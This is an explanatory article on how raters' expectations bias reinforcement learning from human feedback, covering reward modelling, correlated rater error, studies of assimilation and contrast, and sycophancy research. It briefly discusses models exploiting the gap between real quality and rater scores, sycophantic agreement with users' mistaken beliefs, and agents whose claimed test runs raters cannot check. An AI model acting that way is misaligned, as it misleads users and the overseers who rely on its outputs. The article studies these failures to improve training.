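# Evaluator expectation bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback

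## How human ratings train a model and where expectations enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, such as giving a helpful reply to a worried patient or a fair summary of a long document. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and further training makes the system more likely to produce output that the second model scores highly. RLHF shapes much of how chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude respond.

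Expectation bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by what raters already believe or predict, rather than by the real value of the model's behaviour. The model is trained on these ratings, so it learns the shift too.

### The training pipeline

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) splits the method into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Developers usually repeat these steps several times. The policy is the system in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. A language model's starting policy is a network that has already learned to continue text from the web and, in most cases, to imitate sample answers.

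To collect feedback, developers sample two responses to a prompt from the policy and ask a rater which is better. The rater may be the user, meaning the person who wrote the prompt or will act on the answer, but is more often a paid worker. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a short textbook, that developers ask people to compare responses because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The rater picks the better of the two responses even when both are wrong. Many interfaces also have the rater mark how strongly they prefer their choice, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training, so strong and weak preferences count the same.

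The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, maps any number to one between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate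 of who will win.

Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The procedure uses only these choices and has no separate measure of quality, so if raters prefer a response because it matches what they expected, its fitted reward rises just as it would if they preferred it for being better.

In the last step, developers train the policy to earn high reward while staying near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

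$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of output that raters actually compared, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength: a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and pushes harder for reward. (Some papers give the letter $\beta$ to the penalty weight itself, which reverses its meaning.)

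The objective has an exact ideal solution, which practical algorithms approximate:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 1$, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7. Shapira and colleagues note that this step can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one, so the bias must originate earlier, in the reward model and the ratings used to train it.

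### Where expectations enter

In the standard model that Casper and colleagues describe, a rating depends on the human, the example and random noise. An expectation is part of the human's contribution. It persists across examples and pushes ratings in a particular direction, while the noise takes a new value each time. Whether that push is a bias depends on the behaviour's true utility, which is how good the behaviour is, including its consequences, for the person it serves.

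A rater's beliefs can affect a rating in five ways. Raters may mark the same action differently depending on how able they think the agent is, if a clumsy attempt looks like progress in a weak system and carelessness in a strong one. Their beliefs about what is true lead them to favour responses that agree, which is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse the user's view even when it is wrong. Their expectations of how a good answer looks can lead them to reward familiar phrasing or tidy formatting when the content is no better. When they cannot see the facts, such as whether a coding agent ran the tests it mentions, they have to assume something, and the rating depends on that assumption. And when the value of an answer depends on what happens later, as with advice about a job offer, the rating depends on the rater's forecast.

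*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists several other psychological biases that could affect raters, including a pull towards whatever comes first or last and a general readiness to agree. It also suggests that egocentric bias may lead raters to endorse responses that fit their own beliefs and worldview. Of these, only egocentric bias is clearly an expectation bias. Favouring the first of two answers simply because it came first, for example, involves no belief about the answer.

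### Random error and a shared lean

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. By 2023, the method was being applied to language. That year, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick questioned its inherited assumption that any preference can be quantified. Casper and colleagues warned in a survey, also from 2023, that raters' mistakes can be correlated and that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what raters score well.

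Correlated mistakes are more serious than independent ones. Suppose two answers, A and B, have equal true utility. Independent mistakes favor each answer equally often, so A's share of the votes approaches 50% as labels accumulate. Now suppose that one label in five comes from a rater who expects an answer like A and therefore picks it 65% of the time. A's expected share becomes 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%, and more labels of the same kind will not bring it back to 50%. The ranges below extend two standard errors on either side of the expected share.

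| Number of labels | A's share with random error only | A's share with the lean added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40–60% | 43–63% |
| 10,000 | 49–51% | 52–54% |
| 1,000,000 | 49.9–50.1% | 52.9–53.1% |

With a hundred labels, nobody could tell the two situations apart. With a million, the random error almost disappears, leaving a precise but false finding that A is better. Under Bradley–Terry, a share of 53% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12 between two equally good answers. The one in five and the 15-point shift are illustrative values from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). That paper is about a different cause, the stress of the work, and has no measurements of it from real preference data. The arithmetic is the same for any cause that pushes raters in one direction.

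A gap of 0.12 changes little when one answer is plainly better, but it matters when the answers are close. If careful raters would favour B by 52 to 48, the same three-point lean puts A ahead by 51 to 49, and the reward model learns the wrong order. If the lean recurs across thousands of prompts, the reward model can also learn to reward whatever the favoured answers have in common.

Random error also makes the better answer look less far ahead than it is. If raters answer at random a tenth of the time, an 80–20 preference shows up as 77–23. But the better answer still ranks first, and a developer who knows the error rate can correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did using a rate of 10%.

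Hiring more raters helps less when they share an employer and a set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a hypothetical workforce of 1,000, split into groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. In their model, the correlation adds uncertainty but doesn't change the average shift. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters. The usual quality check, which measures how often raters agree, won't remove the bias either, because raters with the same expectation agree with one another.

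### When a prior belief is legitimate

Raters should use what they already know about a subject. If a response states that a common painkiller cures diabetes, a pharmacist should mark it down even if it is well written. If 1% of such claims are true, and the supporting argument looks sound for 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, then a claim with a sound-looking argument still has only about a 3% chance of being true. A rater without the pharmacist's prior belief would be more open-minded but would rate such responses less accurately.

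A rater's expectation is a bias if it moves ratings away from true utility, and it should be judged across all the answers to which the rater applies it. The pharmacist's doubt is not a bias by this test, because it moves ratings closer to true utility on the whole. A rater who has the decisive trial on the screen and still marks the answer down because it sounds wrong is biased. However, even well-founded doubt underrates the one claim in a hundred that is true, and a policy trained on such ratings learns to avoid that claim along with the other ninety-nine. The training effect on that one answer is the same as if the pharmacist had been biased, even though the pharmacist's judgement was sound and only more evidence could have corrected the rating.

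Applying the test requires something to compare the ratings with. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, and proposes a reference set of examples with known labels. Such sets exist for arithmetic and games but are scarce for the tasks that made RLHF attractive. Without one, an experimenter can still hold a response fixed and change only what the rater believes about it. If the rating changes, the belief caused the change, but it remains unclear whether the rating became more or less accurate.

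Even a known score can be a misleading reference for judging human ratings, because ratings that depart from it can train a better agent. Christiano and colleagues compared training on human choices with training on the real reward built into each task, and the human choices worked better on some tasks. They suggest that people may give credit in a way that makes the task easier to learn.

### How developers collect feedback in 2026

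Human comparisons are now one of several kinds of feedback. For mathematics and code, developers check responses automatically against a known solution or a set of tests. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call this the method of choice for training models to reason. Their own experiments are in medicine, law and finance, where an AI judge (a language model that replaces the human rater) marks each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback where automatic checks are unavailable. AI judges can also be biased. Plesner and colleagues averaged scores from three leading judges from different companies to evaluate their trained models, but they caution that the three may share biases.

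Users also supply feedback, often without thinking of it as rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a response will get a "Love" reaction. Training on its predictions, alongside goals for helpfulness and safety, raised the number of these reactions by 28% in live tests. But trained annotators provided the main reward signal for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). User signals such as a thumbs up or a continued conversation were secondary because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

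Leading laboratories still use paid human raters. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in that model's later training. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than 4 million US dollars a day for training-data work that goes well beyond ratings. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

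## What raters believe about the agent's ability

A person who rates a robot or chatbot usually has some idea of how good it is from earlier samples, the maker's name or general reading about AI. This ability belief can affect ratings in two opposite ways. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the level the rater expects, so the same performance gets a higher rating when the rater thinks the performer is capable. In a contrast effect, the rater judges the performance against the expected level, so a mediocre attempt gets praise if the rater thinks the performer is weak and criticism if the rater thinks it is strong. Experimenters have found both effects, so a system with a good reputation won't necessarily get generous ratings.

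### Assimilation

The best-known evidence for assimilation comes from *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects* (Darley and Gross, 1983), in which 70 Princeton undergraduates judged the academic ability of Hannah, a nine-year-old fourth grader. Thirty first watched footage of her in a leafy suburb and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a freelance writer. Another thirty saw her in a bare, fenced school yard in a run-down part of a city and read that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Half of each group then watched the same 12-minute tape of Hannah answering 25 test questions. The experimenters had scripted the tape to be inconclusive, so she got some easy and some difficult questions right, missed others of both kinds, and seemed attentive at some moments and distracted at others. The remaining ten students watched the tape without learning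 anything about her family.

Students who saw only Hannah's background placed her close to her actual grade, whichever background they had seen. Those who also watched her take the test disagreed about her level in reading, mathematics and liberal arts. Students who thought she was well off placed her above her grade, and students who thought she was poor placed her below it. The first group estimated that she had correctly answered 94% of the easy questions and 69% of the moderately difficult ones, while the second group estimated 79% and 53%. Their estimates for the hardest questions were nearly the same. The students who expected more of her also thought the test was harder, which made her mistakes easier to excuse.

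The two groups of students gave different counts of correct answers from the same tape, so at least one count must be wrong. Social class does correlate with school results, and a rater may use a prior belief, but that doesn't justify a wrong count. The background also made little difference until the students had a performance to interpret. Darley and Gross consider whether students who saw only the background had formed a view and kept it to themselves. The forms were anonymous, which makes that less likely.

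The effect is famous, but its size is quite uncertain. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (Jussim, 2015) reports multiple failed replications of classic expectation studies, and meta-analyses that consistently find small or at best moderate effects. In Jussim's view, people's expectations of one another match reality mainly because they are accurate. Groups of 15 also give imprecise estimates. The 1983 result is best read as showing how a belief can change the way people interpret ambiguous evidence. For instance, a rater might take an unexplained step in a proof as a shortcut if it came from a leading model, but as a gap if it came from a small one. The result gives no usable estimate of how much AI ratings would shift.

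### Contrast

The evidence for contrast comes from an experiment that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

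After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The experimenters had programmed all the dog's moves, so it didn't learn anything. It behaved according to its label for two rounds, and in the third it took the alright route in every group. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that round, when all the workers saw the same move.

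| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a mediocre step if the dog had been performing badly and penalized it otherwise. Earlier work had shown that trainers give less feedback as a session goes on, which could have been due to fatigue. Fatigue can't explain this result, because all the groups had worked for the same number of rounds.

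The alright dog, however, received the lowest average feedback, though the difference between it and the good dog was not statistically significant. If workers had judged the step purely by how far it fell below the dog's earlier standard, the good dog should have received the harshest feedback. Workers may have been annoyed to see the alright dog repeat a fault they had already marked down twice. The experiment can't settle whether this was the reason, but it does show that the sign of the feedback can depend on what the learner did before.

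Raters in the two studies also had different tasks. Darley and Gross asked raters to estimate a lasting trait from unclear evidence, and the background information helped fill the gaps. In the other study, the dog's route was clear, and the workers' job was to change its behaviour. Assimilation therefore seems more likely when a rater is unsure what a performance shows, and contrast when a rater can see it clearly and wants to encourage improvement. This is a conjecture, because no experiment here varied clarity and the rater's aim separately.

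### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues consider feedback of this kind useful, and they describe it with a standard quantity from reinforcement learning, the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, or state, and $a$ is an action. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total future reward an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy $\pi$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Both totals multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would normally do.

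Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 10, and the first step determines which one the dog takes. The step onto the alright route then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good dog. The signs match the experiment for the bad and good dogs, but this does not explain the penalty for the alright dog, whose step was no worse than usual.

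When feedback follows the advantage, praise fades as the learner adopts a good habit, so the teacher can stop without announcing that training is over. Bigger improvements earn bigger rewards, which draws attention to the decisions that matter most. The teacher can also reward a halfway step while it is progress and penalise it once the learner can do better, as animal trainers do when teaching a complicated trick.

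An algorithm has to read the feedback correctly to benefit. MacGlashan and colleagues designed one called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats the rater's number $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves its probability unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

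An algorithm can go wrong if it treats the same numbers as a fixed reward for each action. In the dog experiment, a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from the bad and good groups would give the alright step a reward of about −0.5, the average of the bad group's +9.8 and the good group's −10.8. With more labels from the bad group, the reward would turn positive even though the step is the same, so the result depends on when the developer collected the labels.

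Fixed rewards can also create loops. If trainers reward an agent more for returning to the right path than they penalise it for leaving, an agent that maximises total feedback does best by leaving and returning repeatedly. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies that often found such "positive reward cycles".

They also showed that rewarding a correct action can make TAMER abandon it. TAMER is an earlier algorithm that estimates a reward for each action from human feedback and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The rapid rewards had added up to a high estimate for staying still, and the single small reward lowered that estimate below the one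 for moving forward. A trainer who praises a behavior less once the agent has learned it would cause the same kind of forgetting. The scenario was built to expose this fault, so the demonstration doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Pairwise comparisons avoid part of the problem, because under Bradley–Terry only the difference between two rewards matters. For two actions in the same state,

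$$A^{\pi}(s,a) - A^{\pi}(s,a') = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

The agent's usual standard, $V^{\pi}(s)$, cancels out when a rater compares two of its responses. If a rater's high opinion of a model raises both responses' scores equally, it doesn't change which one the rater prefers, but it can still bias a single rating, such as a thumbs up.

A rater's beliefs about the agent's ability can still affect a comparison, because $Q^{\pi}$ also depends on what the agent will do next. The rater cannot observe the agent's policy directly, so they have to estimate it by watching the agent act. If one option takes more skill to complete than the other, an error in that estimate can reverse the rater's choice.

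### The agent the rater imagines

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this second effect. It starts with the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, both in the clip the rater sees and afterwards, but the inland road is better if the car might make a mistake.

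The usual model of human preferences assumes that raters add up the rewards in each clip and ignore what could happen afterwards. A more recent alternative, the regret-based model, assumes that they judge each action by what an ideal agent could make of it. Dandekar and colleagues replace the ideal agent with the one that the rater expects training to produce, whose policy they call $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. The chance that a rater prefers clip $\tau^{+}$ to clip $\tau^{-}$ is then

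$$P(\tau^{+} \succ \tau^{-}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[\sum_{\tau^{+}} \gamma^{t} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau^{-}} \gamma^{t} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with believed advantages in place of rewards. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more consistently the rater picks the option with the higher believed advantage.

Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road is worth 6, and falling off the cliff is worth −90. If the car falls with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $10 - 100p$ on average, so it is the better choice only when $p$ is below 4%. A rater who thinks the risk is 1% values the cliff road at 9 and prefers it. If the trained car actually falls 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0 on average, which is 6 less than the inland road. A rater with too little confidence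 in the car can also choose the worse road. If the rater thinks the risk is 5% but the car never falls, the rater prefers the inland road and gets 6 instead of 10.

A coding agent can face a similar choice between a small patch and a full rewrite that is worthwhile only if the agent can finish it. The better choice depends on the agent's ability, so a rater with no estimate of that ability would lack relevant information.

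### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. They consider a fixed set of comparisons and define the ideal belief as one that would lead raters to give the labels that train the best policy possible from that set. That policy may still be far from perfect. If a rater's belief about the value of one action differs from the ideal by $\delta$, then

$$J_{\text{rater}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

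where $J$ is the average total reward that a trained policy earns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can be at most ten times the error in the belief. The first rater above valued the cliff road at 9 when it was worth 0, so $\delta$ is 9 and the limit is 90. The actual loss was 6.

The limit is so loose because it allows for an agent that meets the same decision at every step forever. An appendix gives a tighter version that accounts for how often the agent reaches that decision. For a car that chooses its road once, at the start of the trip, the tighter limit is 9.

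The theorem assumes that each clip shows a single action, that raters always choose the action they believe is better, and that training produces a policy that follows every preference. It also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, so a mistake in one state doesn't affect the others. The appendix relaxes the assumption of perfectly consistent raters, but it does not cover neural networks, in which a change made for one situation can alter behaviour in many others.

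The proof also needs an assumption that the theorem does not list. It defines $\delta$ as the distance from the ideal belief, but its last step uses the values that the best trained policy would actually achieve. These can differ because many beliefs lead to the same labels. For example, if the car never falls, the cliff road is really worth 10. A rater who believes the risk of falling is 3.9% values the cliff road at 6.1 and still chooses it over the inland road at 6, so this belief counts as ideal under the definition. A rater who believes the risk is 4.1% values the cliff road at 5.9 and sends the car inland. The two valuations differ by 0.2, so the theorem limits the loss to 2, but the car loses 4. If $\delta$ is instead the distance from the true value of 10, it is 4.1 and the limit is 41, so the theorem holds.

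A corollary extends the result to several wrong beliefs by using only the largest error. This understates the possible loss when the errors concern two actions in the same state. If two actions are worth 10 and 8.2, and the rater believes they are worth 9 and 9.2, each belief is off by only 1, but choosing the second action loses 1.8. Bigger errors still permit bigger losses, but these two problems mean that the formula shouldn't be used to calculate a safety margin.

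### A test with simulated raters

Dandekar and colleagues studied agents with real limits by training them to cross a grid of 49 squares, with one goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that deduct 200. An agent with a noise level of 0.3 acts at random 30% of the time, however well it has been trained. Simulated raters assumed the agent had a particular noise level, sometimes the wrong one, when they compared clips. The table gives the average return after training, with the best result for each agent in bold.

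| Noise level the rater assumed | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Raters who had the correct belief about the agent's ability trained the best agent in three of the four columns. The exception was the column where the agent acted at random 10% of the time. There, raters who knew about the random actions trained an agent that scored 1.47, while raters who thought the agent was perfect trained one that scored 3.11. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

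Returns also do not fall steadily as the belief moves further from the truth. For the perfect agent, assuming a noise level of 0.5 worked about as well as assuming 0.1 and better than assuming 0.3.

Dandekar and colleagues emphasise that assuming a perfect agent hurts when the agent is very noisy, because the agent learns to walk beside the cliffs and falls off. The table supports this, but the losses are modest, at 0.37 points for a noise level of 0.3 and 1.09 for 0.5. Underrating the perfect agent led to losses of between 4.4 and 6.2 points. Raters who always assumed perfection had the best average across the four agents, −0.37, while no other fixed assumption did better than about −2.1. For a developer who does not know how able the trained agent will be, assuming perfection was the safest single guess in this grid. A task with more dangerous mistakes could easily reverse that.

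### Beliefs about a self-driving car

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether human raters behave as their model predicts. They recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car, supposedly to help improve it. Each of 15 pairs showed two legal ways to drive the same route, one quicker and one more cautious. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it. Before rating, one group watched the car drive safely and overtake another vehicle, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video.

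People who had seen the crash chose the cautious option more strongly than people who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them bolder, or both.

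The analysis also left out a lot of data. Attention checks removed 113 people, and the researchers dropped another eight at random to make the groups equal, which left 138. They then used only answers given with extremely high confidence, arguing that online workers who report low confidence are often rushing or not paying attention. That may be true, but participants reported their confidence after watching the introductory video. If the crash made some people less sure about the car, the filter would have removed different kinds of answers from each group, and the comparison would no longer be fully random. Analyzing all the answers from everyone who passed the attention checks would have helped settle this.

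The videos also may not have worked by changing beliefs about this particular car, since a crash could make anyone more cautious about driving in general. The researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored the answers for safety. Scores were lower among people who had seen the crash, which suggests that they thought worse of the car. But people who have just watched a crash are likely to write about safety whatever they think the car can do.

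The driving study is still the most direct evidence here that raters' beliefs about an agent's ability can change how they rate it in the kind of comparison used in RLHF. It doesn't show that the change made the ratings worse, and the researchers did not train a car on those ratings.

### First impressions of an AI's accuracy

A much larger experiment found that an early run of good or bad performance made almost no difference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emission figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose one figure for each of ten tables and presented it as an AI's. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven remaining tables, four of which had wrong figures.

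The first three values had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven. The two groups were about equally accurate, missed about the same number of errors and wrongly changed about the same number of correct values. With so many participants, the study would very likely have detected a large effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either judged each table independently or already had opinions of AI too firm for three examples to change.

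The study did not measure what participants thought of the AI after the first three tables, so it can't distinguish between those explanations. The manipulation may also have failed for some people, because anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to think less of the AI. Some errors were easy to overlook. Participants caught 82% of values with misspelled or made-up digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the reporting rules.

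Participants' prior opinions of AI did predict their performance. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall, though they also changed fewer correct values. The association held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result.

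For RLHF, this suggests that a few good or bad samples at the start of a session may matter less than a rater's general trust in AI, at least when the rater can look up the answer. Raters of an open-ended essay or a long piece of code have less to check it against, so they are more like the students who watched Hannah's inconclusive test.

### Calibrating raters

Dandekar and colleagues recommend giving raters a more accurate picture of the agent before asking for preferences. Developers can describe the agent's known limits, such as a vehicle's unusually restricted turning radius, if raters have enough technical knowledge to use the information. They can also collect preferences in rounds, train the agent between rounds, and show raters samples of its current behaviour before each new round. This adds little work, because the developer only has to run the policy and record what it does.

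The same screen could be used to steer raters towards the answers a developer wants. Hiding a car's crashes, for example, would make people more willing to choose fast driving. Dandekar and colleagues consider it steering if the samples don't represent the agent's actual behaviour, and they recommend an unfiltered selection from the current policy. By that standard, their own driving study tested steering, because one group saw a faultless drive and another saw a crash, while both were told they were helping to improve the same kind of car. The result shows that demonstrations can change ratings, but not that representative demonstrations make ratings more accurate.

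Even representative samples could mislead raters about an agent that is still learning, because the samples show its current ability, while the theory depends on what raters believe about its ability after training. Raters who watch a clumsy early version may steer it away from methods that it could soon master, and underrating a perfect agent was the most harmful mistake in the grid experiment. Samples could also cause the contrast effect seen in the dog experiment, where poor earlier behaviour made a mediocre step look good. Much of that effect would cancel out if raters compared two responses instead of rating each one alone.

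Raters can also miss rare failures. Suppose a car falls off the cliff road on 10% of its trips, well above the 4% at which the inland road becomes the better choice. If each rater watches ten random trips, about 35% of raters will see no fall and may conclude that the cliff road is safe. The developer could include a fall in every set, but the samples would then exaggerate the danger. Giving raters the measured failure rate along with the clips would deal with both problems. The developer could check whether this worked by asking raters to predict how often the agent will fail and comparing their answers with its record.

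## Agreement with what the rater or the user already believes

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that sugar makes her children hyperactive. One response agrees with her, and another explains that this is a common misconception. Some raters will choose the response that agrees because they share her belief. Others will know the claim is false but choose that response anyway because it seems kinder. Shapira and colleagues use the term self-agreement for favouring a response that matches the rater's own belief, and they distinguish this from favouring a response because it supports the user.

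Both motives produce the same vote, but they train different behavior. If raters vote for what they believe, the model learns their beliefs and repeats them to everyone, including parents who think sugar is harmless. If raters vote to support the user, the model learns to agree with whatever a parent already thinks, which is sycophancy. An experimenter could tell the motives apart by reversing the user's stated opinion while keeping the two responses the same. Raters who follow their own belief would make the same choice again, and raters who want to support the user would switch. None of the studies below ran this test on human raters, so most of the evidence doesn't separate the two motives.

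### Votes for responses that match the user's views

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen:

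$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favour that feature when the others are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of named features in place of the reward. Sharma and colleagues fitted it by Bayesian logistic regression, starting from the assumption that every weight was probably small and equally likely to be positive or negative. This method returns a range of plausible values for each weight.

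The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features predict the choices almost as well as a large network. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of about 0.24.

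Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though raters also favoured truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without a sixth of the data, or without one of the features, belief matching remained among the strongest predictors. An authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor.

The result depends on how well GPT-4 recognises truthful responses. If GPT-4 and the raters noticed different errors, the adjustment for truthfulness would be incomplete. The belief-matching feature is also broad, because GPT-4 judged agreement with preferences as well as beliefs. For example, giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one matches a preference but isn't sycophantic.

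This dataset also cannot separate the rater's beliefs from the user's. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains that crowdworkers chatted with the model and, at each turn, chose which of two responses to continue with. The rater had written the prompt, so a response that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater, as long as the rater meant what they typed. Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, which may have reduced votes for pleasant falsehoods.

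### When agreement is the right response

A preference for agreement is not necessarily a bias, because users are often right and a model that disputed accurate claims would be less useful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) allows for this by proposing that a response counts as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the response shifted towards that cue, and the shift made the response worse. Three people, including two who co-wrote the paper, applied this definition to 48 conversations, and any two of them gave the same final label 86% of the time. They agreed least about whether the user had given a cue, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

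*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar distinction to 41,783 examples from three preference datasets. An AI judge first classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement.

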